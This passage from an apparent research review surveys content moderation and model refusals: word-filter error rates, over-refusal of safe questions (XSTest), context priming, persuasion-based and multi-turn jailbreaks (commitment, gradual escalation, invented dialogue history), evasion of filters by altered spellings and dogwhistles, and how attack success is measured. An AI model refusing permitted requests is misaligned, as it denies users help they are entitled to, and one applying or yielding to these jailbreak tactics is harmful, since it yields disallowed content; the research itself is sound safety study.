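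AutoMod was just as prone to the opposite error, flagging harmless language. The researchers had a language model write educational or empowering statements around 20 sensitive phrases. Twitch's guidelines allow such statements, but AutoMod flagged 89.5% of them on a moderate setting and 98.5% on the strictest. These percentages may not hold for ordinary chat, because the test used only 20 phrases and a model wrote the statements.

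Other moderation services have problems similar to AutoMod's. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial services, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Google's Jigsaw unit. All five missed too much implicit hate. The paper quotes a ToxiGen sentence that claims a correlation between the melanin in people's skin and their worth, without naming a race or using a slur. The services also relied heavily on group names, such as "black", and flagged too many reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

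Two other studies compared toxicity scorers with language models. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Perspective did no better than chance at recognising toxic text, and small models fine-tuned for the task slightly outperformed large language models. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) covers language that young people consider toxic. Perspective classified 44% of it correctly and a fine-tuned model 60.5%, while most of the large language models got more than half right. Labels from the people concerned may be the best training for such a task. Neither study included a plain word list, so the evidence that such lists handle indirect language poorly still comes mainly from how the collections were built and how AutoMod responded to slurs.

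### Harmless text that filters remove

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its makers deleted every page that contained any entry from a public blocklist, originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this step and compared the two versions.

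The blocklist had reduced the number of pages from 395 million to 365 million, or about 8%. But the text fell from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, or 21%, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that remained. Length alone would produce some of this difference, because a single match removed a whole page and a long page has more chances to contain one.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also estimated the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English and 7.2% in the remaining category.

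These are removal rates, not false positive rates, because nobody labelled all the deleted pages as harmful or harmless. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. The dialect estimates are also uncertain, since they come from a model trained on tweets and most web pages are not much like tweets, but only a very large error could account for the gap between 42% and 6%. The researchers recommend against using blocklists to clean web text.

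Semantic classifiers can over-block too. Scheffler, writing for the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school, describes a 2024 audit of OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text in 11 categories. Researchers at Penn, Haverford College and Penn State ran the tool on scripts from the 100 most-watched television shows on IMDb. It flagged 69% of the real scripts, including half of those from the PG-rated shows tested, and nearly 20% of scripts ChatGPT had written.

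It is debatable how many of these flags were mistakes. Violence was a frequent reason, and since a crime series does contain violence, the classifier may have recognised the content correctly while the policy behind it was too strict for scriptwriting. A customer can make a classifier that outputs a score less strict by adjusting the threshold, whereas making a word filter less strict would mean removing words from the list.

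The most detailed recent figures on a word list come from *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026). The researchers examined 1.5 million messages that users sent to 25 language models in 2023, mostly on a site for comparing models. They wrote a lexicon of patterns, in eight categories, to detect hostility towards the assistant, and compared its flags with labels from OpenAI's moderation model. They then had a language model judge a sample of the lexicon's matches.

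| Category of pattern | Matches judged | Share that were genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 74 | 82.4% |
| Sexual coercion | 78 | 73.1% |
| Threats | 73 | 49.3% |
| Deceptive manipulation | 23 | 39.1% |
| Insults | 70 | 30.0% |
| Demanding speech | 79 | 16.5% |
| Profanity | 78 | 11.5% |
| Identity hate | 76 | 1.3% |

A match counted as "genuine" only if the user was addressing the assistant in their own voice, so a slur in a story or a translation request counted as an error even if the text was hateful. The 1.3% for identity hate confirms that a list cannot distinguish abusing the listener from quoting abuse, but it does not mean that the other matches were harmless.

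Of the 31,755 messages that the lexicon flagged, the moderation model labeled only 10.2% as harassment or hate. Much of the difference comes from their purposes, since many of the messages that only the model flagged were requests for toxic text about third parties. In a sample of 223 such messages, 8.1% were hostile to the assistant. Zeng and colleagues also checked 29 messages that neither had flagged and found four missed cases. That sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but it suggests that running both would still miss some cases.

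### Models that react to single words

A model can have a similar problem when it decides whether to answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions with alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe ones that differ from them as little as possible. One safe question is about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person. A word filter with "kill" on its blocklist would flag both, but a model can answer the first and refuse the second.

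The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and a model from Mistral. They tested Llama 2 and the Mistral model both with and without the developer's written safety instructions. They read every answer and counted those that mixed refusing with helping as partial refusals.

| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
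| Llama 2 with safety instructions | 38.0% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without them | 14.0% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| Mistral without them | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 97.5% |

Röttger and colleagues attribute the unnecessary refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that a model has learnt to associate certain words with refusing and gives too little weight to the rest of the sentence. This would be a natural result if "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, but they could not check because the training data is not public. The explanation fits some results better than others. Llama 2 often refused in responses that identified the question as being about a video game, so it had evidently used the context. GPT-4's refusals mostly concerned private details of fictional characters, which may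 have more to do with a strict privacy rule than with any one word.

GPT-4 refused nearly all the unsafe questions and answered more than nine in ten of the safe ones. No list of single words could separate the pairs that well. The researchers also ran into the Scunthorpe problem when they tried to count refusals automatically by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The program counted GPT-4's answer about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with condolences.

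The models tested in XSTest are now old. In the more recent *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked models to label texts as safe or unsafe, using about 200 items from each of seven test sets, including XSTest and ToxiGen, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The results measure how readily a model flags text, not how often it refuses requests, but the same oversensitivity to words can affect both.

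Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, also a small model, wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. OpenAI's newer gpt-5.4-mini was much better balanced, wrongly flagging 10% and missing 19%. Even the more balanced small models flagged more harmless items on XSTest than on a set of ordinary chat queries, which suggests that alarming vocabulary still causes false positives. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) also reports mainly false positives under one of its three criteria for unsafe text. It attributes these errors to models overreacting to surface signals.

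The tendency to raise false alarms varies between models. Hu also tested a version of the same Llama model with further training in step-by-step reasoning. Its false positive rate was 17%, compared with 85% for the original, but its miss rate was 21% rather than 8%. Specialised moderation models raised fewer false alarms than the general ones, but several missed more harmful items of kinds their documentation did not cover.

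### Disagreement over the labels

All these error rates treat the labels as correct. Three people labelled each of the hate groups' tweets. At least two of them agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. When only two agreed, a filter that disagreed with them may have given the same label as the third person.

HateCheck has much higher agreement because its makers wrote sentences with an obvious answer and left out disputed kinds, including humour, which one of their interviewees called "a value judgment thing". These choices make the errors easier to interpret but remove many cases in which an offensive meaning depends on a joke or an allusion. The sentences also come without any earlier conversation.

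Nearly all the studies use English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages, but it leaves out reclaimed slurs and innocent words that look like slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Word lists should do especially badly on these two tests, so a list might score better in another language mainly because the tests are missing.

### The case for keeping word lists

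People who run word filters usually defend them as fast, cheap, predictable and easy to check. Speed is the strongest of these claims. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the five moderation services accepted between one and 25 queries a second. At those rates, a million messages would take between 11 hours and nearly 12 days. A word filter on an ordinary computer could probably check them in minutes.

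Using a word list saves only a modest amount in fees. Two of the five services were free, and Microsoft charged $0.40 for a thousand calls, or $400 for a million messages. But someone may have to review the word list's false positives. If Zeng and colleagues are right that only about 40% of their lexicon's matches were genuine, around 19,000 of the 31,755 flagged messages were errors for their purpose. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of those would need more than 50 hours.

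Anyone who has a fixed list can also predict what will happen to a message before sending it. Classifiers are not predictable in this way, although their decisions can be very repeatable. When Hu reran the models with different random seeds, their error rates barely changed.

Outsiders can check a word list directly only if the company publishes it. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's blocklist because it was public, but outsiders studying Twitch had to send thousands of messages and infer what the filter blocked. Veale (2024) notes in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* that companies tend to keep their lists secret because a known list is easy to avoid. In 2016 a writer ran an English dictionary through a Coca-Cola promotion that let people add text to images, and found that its filter rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco" without giving customers any way to know why.

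Veale criticises word lists but still thinks every program that generates new text should use one. His main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learnt from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon repeating racial slurs. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Even a crude filter would have stopped the slurs, but probably not Tay's denial of the Holocaust, which can be expressed without slurs.

The figures support a list of this limited kind. AutoMod's perfect score on the posts with inserted slurs shows that a filter can reliably catch a known string. The chat-log lexicon was most accurate on jailbreak attempts, where users often copied the same text, and its 6,403 matches in that category contained only 2,199 different messages. It did much worse on profanity, which people use for many other reasons. The choice of entries therefore depends on how often each string appears innocently in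 a company's own product, so a slur that is safe to block in a children's game may be a bad entry for a history forum.

Disguised spellings weaken even a well-chosen list. When Shukla and colleagues altered the spelling or spacing of 50 sensitive phrases, the recall of Twitch's AutoMod filter fell from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the alteration. AutoMod still recognised almost every variant of a few notorious slurs, presumably because Twitch had put more work into catching them.

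## Experiments on how earlier context changes a model's answers

Researchers who study priming include the earlier conversation that most of those tests leave out. They keep the request the same, or nearly the same, vary the text before it, and count how often the answer changes.

Researchers offer three main explanations for why earlier context changes a model's answers. A model continues patterns it finds in its context. It also tends to give answers that agree with earlier answers. It may also have learnt to refuse mostly from short, direct requests, which would weaken its refusals in long conversations. Experiments provide good evidence that models continue patterns, but the explanation about short requests is still largely a hypothesis.

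### Continuing a pattern

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain things. They placed up to 128 similar questions before each one, all with answers that suited a particular personality, such as a narcissist's. They then measured the probability that the model's own answer would suit the same personality.

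With only a few examples, the probability barely moved. With more, it rose steeply and then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues explain this curve with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Write c for the idea that the text comes from a speaker with the personality, c′ for the idea that it does not, and x for the context. Then

log [P(c|x) / P(c′|x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x|c) / P(x|c′)].

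The left side is the logarithm of the odds of the personality after the examples. On the right, the first term represents the odds before any examples, and the second represents the evidence from the examples.

Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them. The probability is about 3% after five examples, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Most of the increase happens in the middle, even though every example supplies the same amount of evidence. In the researchers' version, each example adds a little less evidence than the one before, so the probability takes longer to rise.

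The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities in data the researchers had held back. The researchers also altered the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to push it towards or away from the personality. This moved the curve sideways, as changing the starting odds would.

Such a close fit is strong evidence that earlier examples add up roughly as they would in Bayesian inference, though it does not prove that the model performs Bayesian inference. If so, safety training makes an abusive speaker improbable at the start, but enough earlier text can outweigh that low starting probability. The experiments used small models and mostly yes-or-no answers, so they are little help in estimating how much text it would take to get an insult from a large commercial model.

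### Consistency with earlier answers

People who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested whether this and six other principles of persuasion work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The team included Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose books popularized the principles.

The researchers used two requests that the model often refuses: to call the user a jerk, and to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each of seven principles, they wrote one version of each request that used the principle and a control version of similar length and tone that did not. They ran each of the 28 combinations 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. A language model judged whether each answer complied, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

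To apply these principles, the user can link the request to an expert (authority), flatter the model (liking), mention a favour they have done (reciprocity), set a time limit (scarcity), report that many others have complied (social proof), or claim a bond like that of a family (unity). To use commitment, the user starts with a smaller request. In the insult experiment, the user first got the model to give a milder insult and then asked it to call them a jerk. The model did so in 18.8% of the control conversations and in all 1,000 conversations that began with the milder insult.

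In the follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. This time they asked only about regulated substances, six in total, and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all. The table gives compliance without and then with each principle.

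| Principle | Insult, 2025 | Drug request, 2025 | Drug request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100.0% | 0.7% → 100.0% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
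| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |
| All | 28.1% → 67.4% | 38.5% → 76.5% | 35.3% → 51.3% |

Across both requests in 2025, the principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, for 70,000 conversations in total, the average rise fell to about 28 percentage points. Commitment was the most reliable principle in this larger set, but the ranking of the others varied by request. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the principles raised compliance only about half the time, partly because without them the model almost always complied with some requests and almost never with others.

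Compliance also varied widely among the control conversations, which all asked for the same insult. It ranged from 2.1% in the control for unity to 90.4% in the control for social proof, which presented the request as part of a study. Ordinary differences in framing can evidently matter more than a principle of persuasion. The two figures in a cell can therefore be compared fairly, but the table is a poor basis for ranking the principles, and the researchers warn against using their results that way.

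It is also unclear why commitment worked so well. Consistency is one explanation, but the model may have continued a pattern, since its context already contained a request for an insult followed by an insult. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by presenting the same exchange as a quotation from someone else's chat. If compliance remained at 100%, the model's own earlier agreement would probably not be the cause. Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works, but they suggest that models learn from human text in which people defer to experts and keep commitments, and that human raters then reward polite, cooperative answers.

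These results concern refusals, not word filters. The user asked for the insult by name and the model repeated it, so a filter with "jerk" on its blocklist would have flagged both messages. Many people would also see no harm in insulting a user who asks to be insulted. The 2026 experiment included no insults, so it leaves open whether the newer models are as easy to lead into offensive language.

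The 2026 effect was consistent, however. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. The researchers chose substances for which models had sometimes refused and sometimes complied in a pilot. This made an effect easier to detect, but the average may not apply to requests that models nearly always refuse. The models sometimes identified the tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up".

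*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results that are harder to reconcile with a simple tendency towards consistency. The researchers had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and questions about safety for ten rounds, and compared each model's stated position before and after. GPT-5 shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%, although each had been arguing a side of its own. When another model deliberately tried to persuade GPT-5 with information, GPT-5 shifted in 72.7% of cases. The opponent's text apparently often influenced a model more than its own text did.

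The same researchers also tested models' actions by giving them tasks in which each available action implied a position. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's actions shifted in 40.0% of cases, considerably more often than its stated views. In a separate test on political questions, Grok 4's answers shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long texts. The shifts were smaller when models did their own web research, ranging from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. A model can give different answers to the same question even without new context, so the smallest of these figures may be chance variation.

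### Refusals learned from short requests

If developers train refusals mainly on single, direct requests, that training may have less effect in a long or unusual context. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) offer this kind of explanation in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They studied five conversations with two versions of one small model. When more of the conversation preceded the same final answer, the model's internal activations for that answer looked more like those for harmless text.

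Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied a related change in three larger open models. They had each model play up to 275 characters, recorded its activations, and compared the average with its activations as an ordinary assistant. They used the difference to measure how close a model was to its default character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the default while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or questioned them about their own nature.

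To test whether this drift matters for safety, the researchers asked a model to play a character and answer a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the model's default, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance from the default accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The choice of character also matters, because the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the default.

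When Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far from the default, harmful answers to a set of role-playing jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and the models' combined score on four tests of ability did not drop. This supports the view that distance from the default helps cause harmful answers rather than just accompanying them.

But the study gives less support to the idea that drift builds up turn by turn. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the change from the previous answer. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. Earlier turns can still have an indirect effect by influencing what the user writes next.

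Much longer conversations may affect models differently. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations on long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Replacing the history with a summary did not reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder largely restored the intended manner. The models were given transcripts of other models' sessions, so the experiment tests the effect of a long history that a model did not write.

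None of these studies varied the length of the requests used in safety training. A direct test would train two copies of a model to refuse the same things, one with short requests and the other with long conversations, and then compare their refusals on both kinds of input. Without such a test, the results are consistent with the explanation but do not confirm it.

### Unrelated text and political opinions

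Earlier text can affect an answer even when it has nothing to do with the question. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, asked models to respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. The test scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic scale (left to right) and a social scale (libertarian to authoritarian).

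Before each statement, the researchers inserted the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article about an everyday object, a kind of music or an American president. They phrased the question in ten ways and combined each phrasing with four instructions that pressed the model for a clear opinion, which gave 40 pairs of scores for each article. A second model converted the written answers into degrees of agreement. Its ratings matched a human reader's on 91% of a sample of 200.

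The table gives the average shift in the model's score when a paragraph was added. An asterisk marks shifts that remained statistically significant after correcting for testing many articles at once.

| Article | Economic shift | Social shift |
|---|---|---|
| Table | +1.19* | +0.33 |
| Cup | +1.02* | +0.40 |
| Sink | +0.68 | +0.97* |
| Classical music | +1.01* | +0.79* |
| Gospel music | +0.58 | +1.46* |
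| Jazz | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25* | +3.01* |
| Barack Obama | −1.58* | −0.57* |
| Bill Clinton | −0.07 | +0.11 |

A one-point shift is meaningful on this test, which put Trump and Joe Biden about one point apart on the economic scale in 2020. Articles on presidents produced the biggest shifts, which is consistent with a model picking up political associations from its context. After reading about a president, the model sometimes imitated him.

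The effect of the objects is harder to explain. In some answers the model drew an analogy, comparing the purpose of a sink with the priorities of an economic system, and in others it spoke as the object. But all six objects moved the economic score to the right, which may mean that any encyclopedia paragraph would have had a similar effect. D'Avenia and Basile compared the results with a prompt that had no extra paragraph, so they cannot separate the effect of a paragraph about a table from the effect of adding any paragraph.

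The main results also come from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed, because the ordinary version refused to respond to too many statements for its scores to be reliable. In two versions of a small Mistral model, the objects had little effect, but some of the music articles still had one. The study is good evidence that unrelated text can move a small model's answers in a consistent direction, but it doesn't show that a table will move every model's answers to the right.

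### Dialogues that differ in one message

Political questions have no agreed right answer, so a shift in a model's answers is not necessarily an error. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use earlier messages to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. They built 12,032 dialogues around photographs of everyday scenes, with a text-only version of each. Every dialogue has three user messages, and every unsafe dialogue is paired with a safe one that differs in only one of those messages.

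In the escalation dialogues, the twins begin with the same two messages, and the harmful purpose emerges only in the last. In the context-switch dialogues, the user states a harmful purpose at the start and then asks ordinary-looking questions, while in the safe twin the user states a harmless purpose and asks much the same questions. A word filter or semantic classifier that receives only the last message would treat the context-switch twins alike and so misjudge one of them.

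Liu and colleagues tested 15 models. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5, for safety in the unsafe dialogues and for helpfulness in the safe ones. Some of the scores follow.

| Model | Safety, escalation | Safety, context switch | Helpfulness, escalation | Helpfulness, context switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.40 | 4.50 | 3.82 | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.32 | 4.00 | 3.45 | 2.75 |
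| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.90 | 4.50 | 3.48 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.45 | 2.85 | 3.55 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.53 | 2.78 |

The models also answered multiple-choice questions about the user's purpose. In unsafe dialogues, 14 of the 15 models recognised the purpose more often when the user stated it at the start than in the escalation dialogues. GPT-5.2 was right 94% of the time when the purpose was stated at the start and 75% of the time in the escalation dialogues. But only nine of the 15 also gave safer answers when the purpose was clear from the start. A model can therefore identify a harmful purpose when asked about it and still help the user.

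Five existing defences had mixed results on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model. Adding a protective instruction to the prompt raised the safety score from 2.42 to 3.74 in escalation dialogues and from 2.87 to 4.05 in context-switch dialogues, with no real loss of helpfulness. But in unsafe context-switch dialogues, the rate at which the model recognised the user's purpose fell from 76% to 54%. The instruction seems to have made the model more cautious without improving its understanding of the conversation.

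The dialogues are mostly about dangers in ordinary places, so the scores do not measure how well a model would recognise an insult that depends on an earlier story. GPT-5 mini was both the judge and one of the models tested, although Liu and colleagues found its scores consistent with human judgments.

### Families of multi-turn jailbreak

Some jailbreaks exploit these effects. In gradual escalation, the user moves in small steps from harmless questions to a disallowed one. Constantin (2026) reports in The Next Web that Cisco's researchers used this method in a July 2026 test to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%.

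Some jailbreaks invent a dialogue history that includes an answer the model never gave. *Response Attack* (Ziqi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates with this method on eight models than nine earlier methods achieved. Jailbreaks with many examples, which Anil and colleagues studied in 2024, rely on the slow and then sudden change that Bigelow and colleagues later reproduced. Other jailbreaks surround a request with harmless text, so that the request is only a small part of what the model reads.

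An invented answer can work, which is evidence against at least the simplest form of the consistency explanation. The model appears to respond to the text in its context whether or not it wrote that text.

### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a model produced the disallowed content, as scored by a stated judge. Many papers instead count the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher figure came from choosing the best of 392 answers to each request, while the lower one came from a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

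Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, without any jailbreak. The judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but most of the other jailbreaks in the earlier study had scored below 60%.

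Judges introduce errors of their own. If α is the true success rate, a judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first model's answers, it will report 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, it will report 46%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers in both cases, but one model looks much safer than the other.

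The choice of requests matters too. The 160 requests came from a study that had presented them as violations of the companies' policies, but some were questions such as how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in the study's political activities category and found that only one was a request that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The problem is worse for offensive language, because people often disagree about what counts as offensive, as the annotators of the hate groups' tweets did.

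Comparisons between jailbreaks have the same weakness. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MT-JailBench* that the ranking of five multi-turn methods changed substantially when all five had the same judge and the same limits on turns and retries. Companies also update their models, so a rate measured on one version may not apply to the next, even under the same product name.

In the two persuasion experiments, the principles raised compliance by about 39 percentage points in 2025 and by 16 in 2026. Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller effect partly to the models' reasoning, but they also changed the requests and the scoring. Within each experiment, the control conversations used the same models and the same judge, so the rise in compliance is much more trustworthy than the difference between the two years. To find out whether newer models resist persuasion better, researchers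 would have to test the old and new models on the same requests, including the insult, and score them the same way.

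## Studies of offence conveyed by reference and analogy

The persuasion experiments used the insult "jerk", which a blocklist can easily include. The office messages modelled on Andersen's emperor contain no such word, but a reader learns from them that the manager is vain. Psychologists who study analogy can explain in some detail how this happens.

### How an analogy conveys an insult

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed an account of analogy that most researchers now broadly accept. An analogy uses knowledge of one situation, called the base or source, to describe another, called the target. Gentner separates attributes, which belong to one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (a planet revolves around the sun).

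Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. The hearer then carries the relations over and drops most of the attributes, so nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow. If the hearer pairs each object bᵢ in the base with an object tᵢ in the target, a relation R carries over as

R(bᵢ, bⱼ) → R(tᵢ, tⱼ).

Some relations do not carry over. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass belongs in the analogy, because it helps explain why one body circles the other. People favour relations that form a connected system, especially one that includes causal relations, and Gentner calls this preference systematicity.

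The table applies this account to the emperor. The user pairs him with the head of department, and the assistant supplies some of the matching events.

| Andersen's tale | The office | Does the answer state it? |
|---|---|---|
| The emperor parades in his new clothes | The manager presents a new strategy | Yes |
| The officials praise the cloth | Everyone admires the strategy | Yes |
| A child calls out that he has nothing on | The intern asks where the strategy is | Yes |
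| There is no cloth | There is no strategy | No |
| The officials fear seeming unfit for their posts | The staff are afraid to speak up | No |
| The emperor's vanity makes him easy to fool | The manager is vain and easy to fool | No |

The last three rows are what Gentner and Smith call candidate inferences (*Analogical Reasoning*, 2012), facts about the target that the reader supplies by completing the pattern. They make up most of the insult, although the assistant never wrote them. Gentner's rules would normally drop vanity because it is an attribute, like the emperor's crown. It probably carries over because it is one of the causes in the story.

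A reader can only draw the analogy after thinking of the tale. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people argued a case and could draw on popular films they had seen. 70% used a film when the case resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the resemblance was mainly structural. An office meeting has little surface resemblance to an imperial procession, but the earlier mention of the emperor already points both the model and the reader to the tale.

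Researchers disagree about whether language models reason by analogy. According to the same overview, GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems in 2023, but a 2024 study found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on problems not in their training data. Both models are now old, and the disagreement matters less for a tale as famous as Andersen's, since a model could produce the insult largely from memory.

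### Metaphor, euphemism, algospeak and dogwhistles

Gentner treats many metaphors as analogies, though some convey only one striking attribute, as when "she's a giraffe" means she is tall. Hostile metaphors also work through candidate inferences. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) point out in *When People are Floods* that describing immigrants as vermin makes extermination seem a natural response, even if the writer never proposes it.

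A euphemism, such as "passed away" for "died", is a mild expression for something unpleasant or taboo. Nearly everyone understands it, and the speaker usually wants to be polite.

Algospeak is language altered to evade automated moderation but remain clear to people, such as "unalive" for "kill". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) contrasts it with traditional coded language, which keeps other people from understanding. Writers of algospeak usually want as large a human audience as possible.

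A dogwhistle has one meaning for the general public and another, often insulting, for a group that knows the code. Many people take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly, while some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) includes the number 88 in a list of extremist codes. H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, so 88 stands for HH, or "Heil Hitler". A blocklist containing 88 would also block harmless mentions of a piano's 88 keys.

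These categories overlap. For example, white supremacists on the forum 4chan replaced slurs with the names of technology companies, which was both algospeak and a dogwhistle. The emperor example is an analogy, because the employee wants colleagues to get the joke and needs no private code.

Offence conveyed by reference or analogy can affect what a model writes as well as what a filter catches. Tests in Zeng, Yang and colleagues' *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds* (July 2025) and *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (August 2026) found that models refuse less often when an offensive meaning is figurative or implied.

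### The 2023 dogwhistle study

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 English dogwhistles, mostly American, from research papers, news coverage and public wikis. Racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms were the most common, with more than 70 of each. Each entry explains the covert meaning and gives a real example.

The researchers then asked GPT-3 what the terms meant, using 480 variants of the terms and 12 wordings of the question. One researcher read all 5,760 answers. Some wordings included a definition of a dogwhistle, and some asked what the term "secretly" means. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of answers when the question had neither, 29.6% when it had only "secretly", 43.7% when it had only a definition, and 54.3% when it had both.

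At least one of GPT-3's answers was right for 80.3% of the terms, so it had information about most of the glossary but seldom produced it without a hint. It did better on terms from political speeches and other formal settings (56.0%) than on internet slang (29.4%), and it explained only 22.9% of transphobic terms. The researchers suggest that GPT-3's training data may have included less text from transphobic communities, and that many of those terms are recent or consist of emoji.

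Explaining a dogwhistle on request is easier than noticing one in a message. Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the harder task with only five real examples. It identified both the term and its meaning in two examples, only the term or only the meaning in another two, and neither in the last. Five examples are far too few to estimate an error rate, especially since every message contained a dogwhistle and the instructions said so.

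They also tested the toxicity scorer Perspective. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck and filled the gap in each with a slur, a dogwhistle or a group's ordinary name, which produced 7,665 sentences. On average, sentences with dogwhistles received the lowest toxicity scores, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic.

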